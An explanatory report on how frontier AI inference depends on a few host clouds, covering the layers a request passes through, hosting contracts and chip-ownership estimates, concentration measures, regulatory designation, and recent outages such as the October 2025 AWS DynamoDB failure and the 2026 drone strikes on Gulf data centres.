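# Concentration of frontier AI inference in a few clouds, and what bank, telecom and electricity regulation teaches about it

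## What does it mean for AI inference to depend on a few clouds?

Inference means running a trained AI model to answer requests. Training, the long computation that produces the model, can pause for a week without any customer noticing, but when inference stops, every product built on the model immediately stops responding.

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra or Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Their makers do not distribute copies, so a hospital or bank using one sends each request over the internet to a data centre that runs the model and returns the answer.

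AI inference depends on two kinds of company. The model provider develops the model and decides who may use it. The host cloud owns the data centres and chips on which inference runs. Google is both for its own models, while OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent computing capacity. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), virtually all of the capacity OpenAI and Anthropic use belongs to their cloud partners. OpenAI's are chiefly Microsoft, Oracle and the chip-rental specialist CoreWeave. Anthropic's are chiefly Amazon and Google, with CoreWeave and SpaceX added in 2026. Many hospitals, banks and software firms therefore rely on AI that runs in data centres owned by about half a dozen companies. A cooling failure, missile strike or government order that affects one of those companies can disrupt service for many of these customers at the same time.

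### One request, layer by layer

Suppose a hospital uses software that drafts discharge letters. When a doctor presses a button, the application gathers the patient's notes, adds an instruction and sends both to an API (application programming interface), the address and format through which one program calls another. The application and the hospital's network are the first layer that has to work.

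The next layer is login and billing. The request carries a key or a signed credential, and a server checks which account it belongs to, whether that account may use the model and whether it has used up its quota. This layer can fail while the model keeps running. *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*, Anthropic's guide for customers who buy Claude models through Microsoft, describes two login methods, one of which relies on tokens from Microsoft's identity service that typically expire after an hour. If that service went down for an afternoon, customers using this method would lose access as their tokens expired.

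After login, the request enters the serving software. Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*, describe how this software works in a large system that they help run at Microsoft. A gateway receives the request. A load balancer checks which machines are healthy and have room, groups requests into batches and limits how much text each may involve. Then the inference engine, which has loaded the model's weights (the numbers that training produced) onto a cluster of AI chips, computes the reply. It caches intermediate results so that it need not reprocess the whole text for every new word. About 60% of the 156 serious incidents in the study began in the inference engine.

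Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip, Amazon's Trainium, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs, and each needs its own optimisation, according to a company statement quoted by InfoQ (2025). Spare capacity on one kind therefore cannot immediately replace capacity on another unless the provider has already prepared the model to run on the spare chips.

The serving software relies on the cloud's control systems. A service's data plane does its actual work, while its control plane creates, changes and deletes the things that do the work. For example, a running server is part of the data plane, while the system that finds a free machine and starts a new server on it is part of the control plane. *Control planes and data planes*, from Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), explains that control planes have more moving parts and are statistically more likely to fail. When a control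 plane fails, a model that is already running may well keep answering, but its operator can't start replacements or add capacity, which people most want to do during a failure. AWS therefore advises customers to keep spare capacity running and not to count on creating it in an emergency.

Under all of this are the data centre's power supply, cooling and network links.

The last layer is legal permission. The provider must have the right to offer the model to this customer in this country, and the cloud must have the right to host it. Microsoft sells access to Claude only to customers with a paid subscription and a billing account in a country where Anthropic offers the models. Permission can also be withdrawn. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, a 2026 paper on how insurers treat AI losses, lists a regulator's decision to pull a model from the market as one example of upstream failure.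 Such a decision would affect every company that had deployed the model at once, and engineers could not restore service by switching to another server, as they can when a server fails.

The letter reaches the doctor only if every layer works. The service's availability, the share of time it works, is therefore lower than that of any single layer. Suppose there are five layers that each work 99.9% of the time and fail independently. All five work at once 0.999⁵ of the time, or about 99.5%. Each layer is down for just under nine hours a year, but the whole service is down for about 44.

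An interruption does more damage when the request comes from an agent, an AI system that carries out a long task by itself, because the agent may stop hours into its work with nobody watching. On one of Anthropic's services, an agent can run for six hours before a person or program has to renew its login.

### Two routes to the same model

A customer can buy access to a model through the provider's own interface or through a cloud marketplace, which offers the model alongside the cloud's other services and on the same bill. The main marketplaces are Amazon Bedrock, Microsoft Foundry and Google's Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform. ERP Today's *Managed Claude on Google Cloud Shows the Model-Governance War Is Heating Up* identifies the Google platform as the former Vertex AI.

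The marketplaces used to be more exclusive. Until April 2026, developers had to use Microsoft's Azure cloud for most OpenAI services, as Axios' *OpenAI to make its models available via Amazon's servers* (2026) reports. A day after Microsoft and OpenAI revised their deal, Amazon began offering OpenAI's models in preview. On 8 September, Amazon made OpenAI's newest model at the time generally available, as AWS's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra is now generally available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) announced.

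Who actually runs the model depends on the route, and the product names are a poor guide. Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS* and the company's Foundry guide together give this picture for Claude:

| Route | Who runs the serving software | Who handles login and billing | Where inference runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own interface | Anthropic | Anthropic | Capacity rented from cloud partners |
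| Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic | AWS | AWS, or possibly elsewhere for workspaces older than 18 September 2026 |
| Amazon Bedrock | AWS | AWS | AWS |
| Foundry, "Hosted on Azure" | Anthropic | Microsoft | Azure |
| Foundry, "Hosted on Anthropic" | Anthropic | Microsoft | Anthropic's infrastructure |

OpenAI's models on Azure follow yet another pattern: there Microsoft runs the inference itself, according to InfoQ (2026).

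The bottom row of the table shows that Claude Fable 5.2 is available through Foundry only in the version that Anthropic hosts. Anthropic rents nearly all its capacity, so a bank that buys the model from Microsoft and logs in through Microsoft may well depend on a data centre that belongs to Amazon or Google.

The routes are partly separate. Claude Platform on AWS draws on a different pool of capacity from both Bedrock and Anthropic's own interface, and Anthropic tells customers that they can switch routes when one fails. A shortage in one pool need not affect the others, but a fire in a building that serves two of them could disrupt both.

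The route also determines who decides when to retire a model. Providers regularly retire old models, but on marketplaces that a partner operates, the partner sets the date, according to Anthropic's *Claude on Amazon Bedrock (Opus 4.6 and earlier)*. The same model can therefore remain available on one route after it has been retired on another.

### Regions and availability zones

Cloud providers have long sold protection against the loss of a building. A region is an area in which a provider clusters its data centres, and an availability zone is one or more data centres within it that have their own power, cooling and network connections. AWS's *Regions and Availability Zones* reports that AWS has 123 zones in 39 regions, and that each region has at least three zones, all within 100 km of one another.

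Zones must be close enough together to copy data between them within milliseconds, but far enough apart that one flood or power cut does not disable two. AWS's *Availability Zones* reports that zones share no generators or cooling equipment, and that AWS staggers its software updates so that a bad one does not reach a whole region at once. A bank that runs its systems in two zones can keep operating if either one fails.

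Inference can spread even more widely, because a request to a model mostly carries its own data. A cloud can send it almost anywhere that has free chips, whereas an ordinary banking system has to stay close to its database. AWS began offering this for OpenAI's models in two versions (*Amazon Bedrock expands API support and introduces Cross Region Inferencing*, 2026). One keeps requests within a set geography, such as the United States. The other sends them to any commercial region that has the model, and costs less per token (the word fragments providers use to meter text). Google Cloud has a similar arrangement and recommends its global option to improve availability and reduce errors.

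Spreading requests across regions helps against a local fault, but many customers cannot use every region, because law or contract requires them to keep data in one country or bloc. It also helps little if the fault is in something the regions share, such as a login system or the model itself. When chips run short everywhere, some customers have to wait. Google already gives customers who have paid a fixed fee to reserve capacity priority over those who pay by use, so a hospital that pays by use waits behind an advertising agency that has reserved capacity.

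### Four ways to describe the danger

A single point of failure is a component whose loss stops a whole service because nothing else can take over its work. One example is the system that opens and closes AWS customer accounts, which runs in only one region, us-east-1 in Virginia, according to AWS's *Appendix A*. If it fails, a company in Frankfurt whose recovery plan starts with opening a new account cannot begin its recovery, even if every machine in Frankfurt is working. AWS tells customers to open, before a failure, any accounts they might need.

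In a common-cause failure, one event disables several supposedly separate components together. For example, Iranian drones and missiles knocked out two of the three zones in AWS's United Arab Emirates region, according to *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (Christian, 2026). Customers who had paid for a second zone as a backup could lose both. Data-residency rules also prevented some from moving abroad. When AWS explains the spacing of its zones, it names hazards such as earthquakes, fires, tornadoes and floods, but not deliberate attacks.

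Concentration risk is the danger of relying on very few suppliers. For a single bank, *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) defines it as dependence on one provider's availability, prices, usage policies and retirement dates. The bank can measure that dependence and line up a substitute. For a whole economy, the risk arises because thousands of firms have each made the same sensible choice. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) puts the combined market share of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google at 80%, so a flaw at any one of them could spread quickly to every application built on its models. The same paper counts it as a mitigating factor that each provider maintains several families of models, which fail in different ways. This variety helps with flaws in a model, but much less with a failure of the login system or data centre that the families share.

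A fourth party is a supplier's supplier, which the customer depends on but has no contract with. If a bank buys directly from Anthropic and Anthropic rents from Amazon, Amazon is the bank's fourth party. The bank has no agreement with Amazon that covers this service, so it has no contractual right to inspect the data centre or be told about problems there. It may not know which companies are involved, because Anthropic reserves the right to change the subservices behind Claude Platform on AWS without notice.

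### What designation means

A company's private contracts bind only the next company in the supply chain, which is one reason governments use designation. Designation is a formal decision by a public authority that a named firm, function or asset is critical, and it triggers legal duties.

Designating individual firms is the form of regulation now closest to being applied to AI. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) and the UK's critical third parties regime both let authorities designate technology suppliers on which the financial sector depends. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) reported in July that the UK was expected to designate major AI providers by the end of the year, which would put them under governance duties much like those of the financial firms they serve. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) argues that the UK regime is meant for exactly the kind of failure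 that hits every firm using the same model at once.

An authority can instead name a function, such as carrying emergency calls, and impose duties on whoever performs it. Or it can name an asset, such as a particular electricity substation, and require its owner to protect that site.

For the hospital's discharge letter, the three forms would cover different things. Naming Anthropic or Amazon would cover the company wherever it operates, but would miss a new host cloud that took over the work next year. Naming clinical inference as a function would also cover the new host, if someone could tell clinical requests from the others on the same machines. Naming a data centre would protect one building, but with global routing the next letter may come from another.

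## How concentrated is the hosting of frontier models?

Concentration can mean that a few companies own most of the world's AI chips, that a few run most of the requests to a given model, or that a few sell most of the access to it. People often quote a figure for one of these as if it described another.

SpaceX owns Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, and rents it to Anthropic. A law firm that buys Claude directly from Anthropic might get its answers from that data centre. SpaceX would then be hosting the model on its own chips, but a breakdown of sales would list the purchase under Anthropic.

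### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The series ends in 2025 because the data for the first quarter of 2026 were not yet final.

Google is the largest owner of AI chips, with roughly a quarter of the total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). All Chinese companies together own just over 5%, less than any one of the top American firms.

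To get these figures, Epoch AI first estimates how many AI chips Nvidia, Google, AMD, Huawei and Amazon have supplied. It then divides the chips among owners, using company accounts, analysts' research and press reports. Because chips differ in power, it converts them all into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that could in theory do as many calculations per second. It runs a simulation many times, drawing each uncertain input at random, and reports the median result with error bars from the 5th to the 95th percentile. It estimates Google's fleet at about 5.0 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 4.3 to 5.9 million. Epoch AI gives no range for the 71%.

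The estimate counts chips when the manufacturer books the sale, which can be months before anyone switches them on. Companies had bought about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but perhaps only 12 to 16 million were running. The estimate also leaves out chips smuggled into China, though there are probably too few of them to change it much.

Counting only the chips they own may understate how much capacity the big clouds control. Epoch AI notes that Microsoft rents some chips from smaller clouds and rents them out to its own customers. In early 2026, CoreWeave, a smaller cloud, earned 45% of its revenue from a single customer, which Epoch AI takes to be Microsoft. A company that buys computing capacity from Microsoft may therefore be using CoreWeave's machines.

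Most of this capacity doesn't run frontier models at all. Meta and Google use a great deal of theirs to choose advertisements and posts, and many other firms run smaller or openly available models. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) concludes that the five best-equipped developers probably had less than half of the world's running capacity between them. For four of the five, Epoch AI has since published these estimates of what each used at the end of 2025:

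| Developer | Capacity used (million H100-equivalents) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |

The OpenAI estimate is the best supported. OpenAI disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of power capacity, and a separate calculation from its cloud spending gives nearly the same number of chips. The Anthropic estimate relies on a leaked memo in which OpenAI put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts, about three-quarters of its own. Anthropic's reported cloud spending was only 42% of OpenAI's, which could mean that the memo overstated Anthropic's capacity, or that Anthropic pays less for its chips and added many late in the year. For Google, Epoch AI had to guess how much of the fleet its AI laboratory uses, which is why that interval is so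 wide.

All four figures cover research and training as well as inference.

### Who hosts OpenAI's models

Besides Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, OpenAI has contracts with Google, signed in 2025, and Amazon, signed in February 2026.

According to Epoch AI, the April 2026 revision of Microsoft's contract with OpenAI also ended OpenAI's 20% share of the revenue Microsoft earns from running OpenAI's models for its own customers. Epoch AI thinks the machines Microsoft uses for this could amount to as much as a quarter of OpenAI's own fleet, and it leaves them out of the OpenAI figure above. Without a revenue share, outsiders can't use OpenAI's accounts to estimate how much of its inference Microsoft runs.

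### Who hosts Anthropic's models

At the end of 2025, Anthropic depended heavily on one site. Epoch AI estimates that the Indiana campus Amazon built for Anthropic held about 470,000 H100-equivalents, or about 40% of Anthropic's estimated total, with an uncertainty range of 27% to 56%. Ownership shares by company don't show this dependence because they combine all of Amazon's buildings.

Anthropic's capacity has grown quickly since. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, has it rising from 1.4 gigawatts in 2025 to 5 in 2026 and more than 15 in 2028. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before selling shares to the American public, contains much of what is known about where that capacity comes from. Anthropic filed it on 26 October and amended it on 2 November.

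Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, but by the end of June it had signed leases worth $321.4 billion that had not yet begun (*Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*, Global Data Center Hub, 2026). The table below gives its main contracts with host clouds. The terms for Google, Amazon and Microsoft come from *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026), the SpaceX total from *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026), and the notice terms from *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026).

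| Host | Amount | Period | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Anthropic pays the difference if it spends less |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Anthropic pays the difference if it spends less, and can cancel only over a serious breach that Amazon fails to fix |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | Anthropic can cancel only over a breach by Microsoft, or for capacity that Microsoft has not delivered |
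| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | Through 2029 | Either side can leave on 90 days' notice, after initial periods that end in January and March 2027 |

The SpaceX contracts are unusual in size and notice period. At full delivery they cost about $3.1 billion a month, or $37 billion a year. The minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft total about $34 billion a year when spread evenly over their contracts. SpaceX's share of the machines is smaller than its share of these payments, because short-term capacity, according to Anthropic, costs it significantly more than comparable capacity under its multi-year contracts.

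Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, including $5.0 billion under short-term commitments with a supplier it did not name. SpaceX reported that one unnamed customer paid it $5.0 billion in the same quarter, and Bloomberg identified the customer as Anthropic. Cape Fear Advisors compares the two figures but doesn't go beyond Bloomberg's report. If the two sums are the same money, about half of Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure went to a supplier that could give notice in January and end the first contract by early April.

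Ninety days is long compared with a power cut, and Anthropic would have time to move work elsewhere if it could find the chips. Chips may be hard to find. Their rental prices rose by about 30% in early 2026, and Epoch AI thinks OpenAI and Anthropic are the most likely cause. A withdrawal would probably mean tighter usage limits and slower service for customers.

Anthropic has contracts with other smaller hosts besides CoreWeave. *Data center builder Nscale files for IPO after multibillion-dollar Anthropic deal* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that Nscale filed in September to sell shares to the public, after signing a contract with Anthropic that the article describes as multibillion-dollar. Lambda, another company that rents out chips, also has a contract with Anthropic.

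Some of this capacity may never arrive. Anthropic has made about $895 billion in commitments of all kinds, of which about $214 billion either can be terminated or depends on conditions, such as whether the supplier can raise money or find a building. Nscale has promised only its "best efforts" to obtain financing. Most of the Lambda contract, $34.9 billion, ends if Lambda fails to secure the lease on its facility. Anthropic expects to pay only about $4.3 billion of that $214 billion by the end of September 2027, so for the next year it will still depend mostly on the large hosts.

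### What Anthropic tells investors about its dependence

Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent computing capacity to Anthropic, compete with it, have invested in it and buy its models. In the risk disclosures required for its planned share sale, Anthropic calls these relationships "multifaceted and complex" and warns that the three companies could "prioritize their own compute needs", as Forlini reports. They might also learn enough about Anthropic's business from its orders to compete better against it.

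Amazon's stake in Anthropic was worth about $74 billion by one valuation from early 2026 (Fortune, 2026), but it doesn't seem to carry much formal control. The $32 billion of it that was in shares had no votes, and Anthropic's filing describes the holders of its non-voting Class N shares as primarily strategic business partners. A cloud would have more leverage over Anthropic as its supplier of computing than as its shareholder.

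The amended filing added a warning that some suppliers need outside financing to buy chips, and that if they can't get it, contracted capacity "may be delayed, repriced, reduced, or not delivered".

Anthropic spent years building software that decides which work runs on which chips across its clouds, so it can shift some work away from a supplier in trouble. It is also starting a programme called Anthropic Direct, under which partners find the land and power and manage the data centres, and Anthropic leases the chips. The leases come to $125.2 billion over five years. The programme would make Anthropic less dependent on its competitors, but other companies would still own and run the buildings.

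### Google and SpaceX host themselves, and others

Google runs its Gemini models in its own data centres. SpaceX, which acquired the AI developer xAI, does the same with xAI's Grok models, mainly at its Colossus sites in Memphis. Neither company could lose its hosting because an outside provider ended a contract.

Google and SpaceX also rent computing to rivals. About half of Google's AI computing serves Google Cloud, whose customers include businesses using Gemini and outside companies such as Anthropic. SpaceX rents Anthropic Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2, its second Memphis data centre, where xAI is expanding its own operations.

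Hosting therefore overlaps more than a list of model providers suggests. A bank might buy both Gemini and Claude, which come from competing companies, so it can use one if the other fails. But a serious fault in Google's shared systems could disrupt Gemini and part of Claude's service at once.

### Which route customers use

Estimates of the share of Anthropic's revenue that comes through clouds differ by about a factor of two. Epoch AI estimates that 20 to 25% of Anthropic's inference revenue in 2025 came through the clouds' own interfaces. Anthropic's filing puts the share of its sales that went through cloud partners at 47% in 2025 and 48% in the first nine months of 2026, according to *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic's IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (McEachran, 2026). The 2026 share comes to about $16 billion.

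Epoch AI estimated that clouds sold roughly $1 billion of Claude in 2025, a year in which Anthropic's total revenue was about $4.5 billion. It based the estimate on a press report that Anthropic paid its cloud partners $360 million as their share of that year's revenue. Epoch AI reasoned that the clouds keep 20% to 40% of what their customers pay for Claude, which implies sales of $0.9 billion to $1.8 billion.

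If 47% is right, sales through the clouds were about $2.1 billion, and the clouds kept only 17%. Because 17% is just below Epoch AI's range, a slightly wrong assumption about the split could explain most of the gap. The filing's figure may also include sales that Epoch AI's leaves out, such as those where a customer pays through a cloud's marketplace but Anthropic runs the model. The filing is the better source for the share of money that passes through the clouds, since Anthropic has its own books and is legally liable for what it tells investors.

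Neither figure measures hosting. The 52% of sales that did not go through a cloud partner in 2026 still depended on somebody else's data centres.

### A concentration index, and what it misses

Economists often measure market concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which is the sum of the squares of each company's percentage share. A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, and a market of a hundred equal firms scores 100. American antitrust agencies generally treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

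The ownership estimates are just good enough for a rough calculation:

- Google has about 25%, which contributes 25² = 625.
- Meta has about 10%, which contributes 10² = 100.
- Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle share the remaining 36 points of the 71%. An even split contributes 3 × 12² = 432. The most uneven split that keeps all three no larger than Google contributes 25² + 11² = 746.
- Everyone else has 29%. This contributes almost nothing if the owners are all tiny, and about 140 if none holds more than 5%.

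The total is between about 1,160 and 1,610, which is moderately concentrated by the American standard. But the result depends on whether the market includes Meta, which has no cloud business and so could not have rented to a company looking for a host in late 2025. Excluding Meta increases the other shares and raises the range to between about 1,300 and 1,870, the upper end of which is highly concentrated.

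An individual customer can learn very little from either range. Suppose a hospital sends all its requests to Claude on Amazon Bedrock, where AWS runs the model. The same index, calculated for the hospital's own hosts, is 10,000. A second hospital divides its requests equally between Claude and GPT-6 Astra, both on Bedrock. Its index is 5,000 by model provider but still 10,000 by host, and an AWS failure could stop both models. A third divides its requests equally between Gemini on Google's cloud and GPT-6 Astra on Microsoft's, so its index is 5,000 by both model provider and host. The index does not measure whether any of these hospitals could switch in time.

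A fourth hospital might not be able to calculate its index by host. It splits its requests evenly between Gemini and Claude, and buys Claude directly from Anthropic. The Gemini requests run at Google. Anthropic's software routes the Claude requests, which may go to Amazon, SpaceX or Google. The hospital's index could be anything from a little over 2,500, if Anthropic spreads the Claude requests across many other hosts, to 10,000, if they all run at Google too.

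All four hospitals buy in the same market, so the market-wide concentration index is the same for each. If a dozen new clouds opened next year, that index would fall, but the first hospital would depend on AWS as much as before.

### What nobody publishes

No provider or cloud publishes how many requests each host handles, or how many come from hospitals, banks or power companies. Anthropic has disclosed that two customers each accounted for 12% of its revenue in 2025, but has not named them. Some banks must keep registers of their suppliers for regulators, but these cover only one sector.

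Contract values are a poor measure of how much inference each host runs, because they can also cover training. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving customers and $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). A host with a $100 billion contract might be training next year's model, and losing that host for a day would delay research without affecting customers. A much smaller contract might cover all the inference for customers whose data has to stay in one country.

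To find out how many hospitals would lose their AI software if AWS's Virginia region failed, a health ministry would have to ask the model providers, the cloud companies, the software firms in between, and probably the hospitals too.

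## What has failed so far, and at which layer?

Since October 2025, AI services and the clouds beneath them have failed because of faulty control software, a supplier's botched network maintenance, broken logins and overloaded or malfunctioning models. Drones have also wrecked data centres. These are the main cases:

| Start | Who had the failure | Duration | Layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 October 2025 | AWS, Virginia | 14½ hours | Cloud control systems |
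| 1 March 2026 | AWS, UAE and Bahrain | Months, with some data lost for good | Buildings and power |
| 20 April 2026 | OpenAI | 1 h 42 min | ChatGPT and login |
| 28 April 2026 | Anthropic | 1 h 18 min | Login |
| 23 July 2026 | OpenAI | 6 h 42 min | A supplier's network |
| 25 July 2026 | OpenAI | 51 min, then 34 min | Login |
| 24 August 2026 | Anthropic | 2 h 46 min | Serving of several models |

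### The AWS outage of October 2025

Any host cloud can fail, as Google Cloud did in London in October 2026, but the AWS outage a year earlier is unusually well documented. AWS commits to publishing an account of failures that broadly affect customers. Its *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) covers a failure in the Virginia region that lasted from 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October to 2:20 p.m. the next day.

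DynamoDB is a database in which many other AWS services keep their own records. Programs find it through DNS (the domain name system), the directory that turns a name into the numerical addresses of machines. The machines behind DynamoDB change constantly, so AWS uses software to keep the directory up to date. A program called the Planner regularly writes a new plan, which lists the machines each name should lead to. Three copies of a second program, the Enactor, run in three availability zones and put the plans into effect. The fault arose when two of those copies got in each other's way:

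1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the last one applied, and started work. It then ran into unusually long delays.
2. The Planner kept writing newer plans, and a second Enactor quickly applied one of them.
3. The slow Enactor finally reached DynamoDB's main entry for the region and replaced the new plan with its old one. It had checked the plan's age only at the start, and by now that check was out of date.
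4. The second Enactor began its routine clean-up, which deletes very old plans. It deleted the one now in use, and with it every address for DynamoDB in the region.
5. The deletion left the system in a state in which no Enactor could apply any plan at all, so engineers had to repair it by hand.

Programs, including much of AWS's own software, could no longer open new connections to DynamoDB in Virginia. Engineers found the source of the problem within 50 minutes and had restored the directory by 2:25 a.m.

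The outage then lasted nearly twelve more hours. AWS's system for managing its rented servers holds a short lease on each physical machine and needs DynamoDB to renew these leases. Many had expired while the database was down. When DynamoDB came back, the system had so many leases to renew at once that the renewals timed out before they could finish. AWS had no established procedure for this. Engineers held back incoming requests and restarted the system piece by piece, and at 5:28 a.m. customers could begin to start new servers again.

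Many of the new servers had no working network connection at first because another system was still clearing its own backlog. Automatic health checks therefore wrongly flagged working equipment as broken and took it out of service. At 9:36 a.m. engineers turned off the automatic removal, which brought the equipment back.

Servers that were already running kept running all night. A model loaded onto its chips before the fault could have kept computing, but requests might not have reached it. The AWS service that issues temporary login credentials had errors for about an hour and a half overnight, and again for about as long in the morning.

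Some customers also could not sign in to AWS's management console in regions outside Virginia. Redshift, an AWS data-analysis service, rejected queries in every region from customers who used one type of credential, because a defect made each query depend on a system in Virginia. A company in Frankfurt using that credential could have been unable to run queries for an hour and a half, even if it had put nothing in Virginia.

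In its account, AWS does not discuss Bedrock or name any outside AI company. One such company, the AI search company Perplexity, did go down, and its chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, blamed AWS that day.

Running copies in separate availability zones did not help here, because every copy had the same software flaw. AWS later switched off the Planner and Enactor worldwide until it could fix them, so other regions presumably had the flaw too.

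### The drone strikes in the Gulf

Early on 1 March 2026, Iranian drones began hitting AWS's data centres in the Gulf. AWS first said that "objects" had caused sparks and fire at one site in the UAE (W.Media, *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes*). Two days later it confirmed that drones had "directly struck" two sites there and that another had exploded near a site in Bahrain and damaged it (Bloomberg, *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain*, 2026). The strikes damaged the buildings and cut their power, and water from the fire-suppression systems caused more damage.

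The two damaged sites in the UAE were in different availability zones. The region's third zone kept working, but according to The Nation Thailand, AWS acknowledged that some services there were affected because they depended on the other two. A customer whose own systems were all in the undamaged zone could still have had trouble.

Repairs have gone slowly. In the spring, AWS suspended billing in the region and advised customers to move everything they could reach to other regions, according to Tom's Hardware. At the end of April, it still listed 37 services in the UAE as disrupted (Khaleej Times, *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months*, 2026). On 15 September, it announced that some data was gone. *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that AWS cannot recover data stored only in one of the three UAE zones, and that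 the Bahrain region is effectively offline. AWS has three sites in Bahrain and cannot restart several of them (AFP, *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centers*, 2026).

By then, most customers had resumed work in other regions, using backups or data they could still copy out, but those whose only copy was in the lost zone had nothing to restore.

An AI model is easier to replace than a customer's records, since its provider has copies of the weights elsewhere. The provider loses chips and somewhere to run them. Justin Copie, who heads an AWS partner company, told Haranas that people do not realise how scarce inference capacity is. But if a hospital's only copy of a patient's notes was in the destroyed building, a working model in Frankfurt could not write the discharge letter.

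It is unclear whether Iran's strikes on AWS facilities interrupted any frontier model. The American military runs an unclassified version of Claude on AWS but did not disclose whether the strikes affected its operations, according to *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*.

### Outages at the model providers

On 28 April 2026, between 17:34 and 18:52 UTC, people could not reach Claude's website, and API requests failed at a high rate because the system could not authenticate them. Anthropic's *Claude.ai unavailable and elevated errors on the API* (2026) lists six affected products, including the government version of Claude, but gives no cause. Bedrock, which AWS runs itself, is not on the list, so customers who had already set up access through it may have been able to keep working.

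OpenAI had a similar outage eight days earlier. For an hour and 42 minutes, ChatGPT failed for some users, mostly in South America, India and Europe, and some people could not log in to OpenAI's coding tool or developer platform, according to OpenAI (2026).

According to OpenAI (2026), its outage on 25 July was caused by a configuration change to its live systems that was incompatible with an internal service used by login and other functions. ChatGPT, the API and the coding tool all had errors for 51 minutes, recovered, and then had errors for another 34. This could happen without any host cloud failing, and spreading the models over more data centres would not have prevented it.

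Two days before that, OpenAI's users had seen similar symptoms for a different reason. An infrastructure provider's network maintenance went wrong and disrupted traffic in and out of one region, according to OpenAI (2026). Service recovered after three and a half hours. Then the provider's automatic defences against denial-of-service attacks, in which an attacker floods a network with traffic, disrupted it again for part of the next three hours. As in the AWS outage, an automatic safeguard prolonged the recovery.

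BTW Media noted that OpenAI did not name the provider or the region during that outage. A bank that wanted to switch to a rival's model that morning could not tell whether the rival used the same network, which is an example of the fourth-party problem.

Most of the serious incidents that Ranganathan and colleagues studied at Microsoft began in the inference engine, so login faults are probably not the most common kind. But unlike an engine fault, which may affect only one model, a login fault can shut customers out of all of them.

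Several models can also fail together even when login works. On the night of 24 August, Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and other Anthropic models had high error rates for nearly three hours, so switching from Fable to Opus would have helped customers little.

### Turning percentages into hours

Model providers publish availability as a percentage, usually over the last 90 days. Ninety days contain 2,160 hours, so each percentage point of lost availability equals 21.6 hours. The table converts the percentages from two versions of Anthropic's status page into hours, using the pages from 31 March (Anthropic (2026)) and 26 August (Anthropic (2026)).

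| Product | 90 days to 31 March | Hours down | 90 days to 26 August | Hours down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude website | 98.89% | 24 | 99.36% | 14 |
| Claude API | 99.04% | 21 | 99.46% | 12 |
| Claude Code | 99.27% | 16 | 99.38% | 13 |
| Claude for Government | 99.88% | 2.6 | 100.0% | about 0 |

People often associate telephone networks with "five nines", or 99.999% availability, which allows about 1.3 minutes of downtime over 90 days. Even in its better period, the Claude API was down 540 times as long. The 78 minutes of downtime on 28 April alone equal what five nines would allow over nearly fifteen years.

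The table leaves out that April outage because its first period ends on 31 March and its second begins on 29 May. The government version's near-perfect record is therefore partly due to the choice of dates.

"Hours down" is also a simplification, because few of these incidents stopped every request. On 27 March, Anthropic reported that requests to one model, Claude Opus 4.6, were failing at a rate of about 0.4%, and kept the incident open for another three hours. A hospital sending 1,000 requests at that rate would have lost about four. The same percentage on a status page can come from a short total failure or a much longer partial one, and these require different precautions.

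Averaging also hides some downtime. OpenAI warns that its availability figures combine all customer tiers, models and error types, and that individual customers' experience may differ (OpenAI's *Elevated Errors On API* (2026)). A customer that uses only the newest model could have far more downtime than the average. Anthropic's API figure evidently leaves out legal interruptions too, since the second period it covers includes the weeks in June 2026 when a government order kept two Anthropic models off the market.

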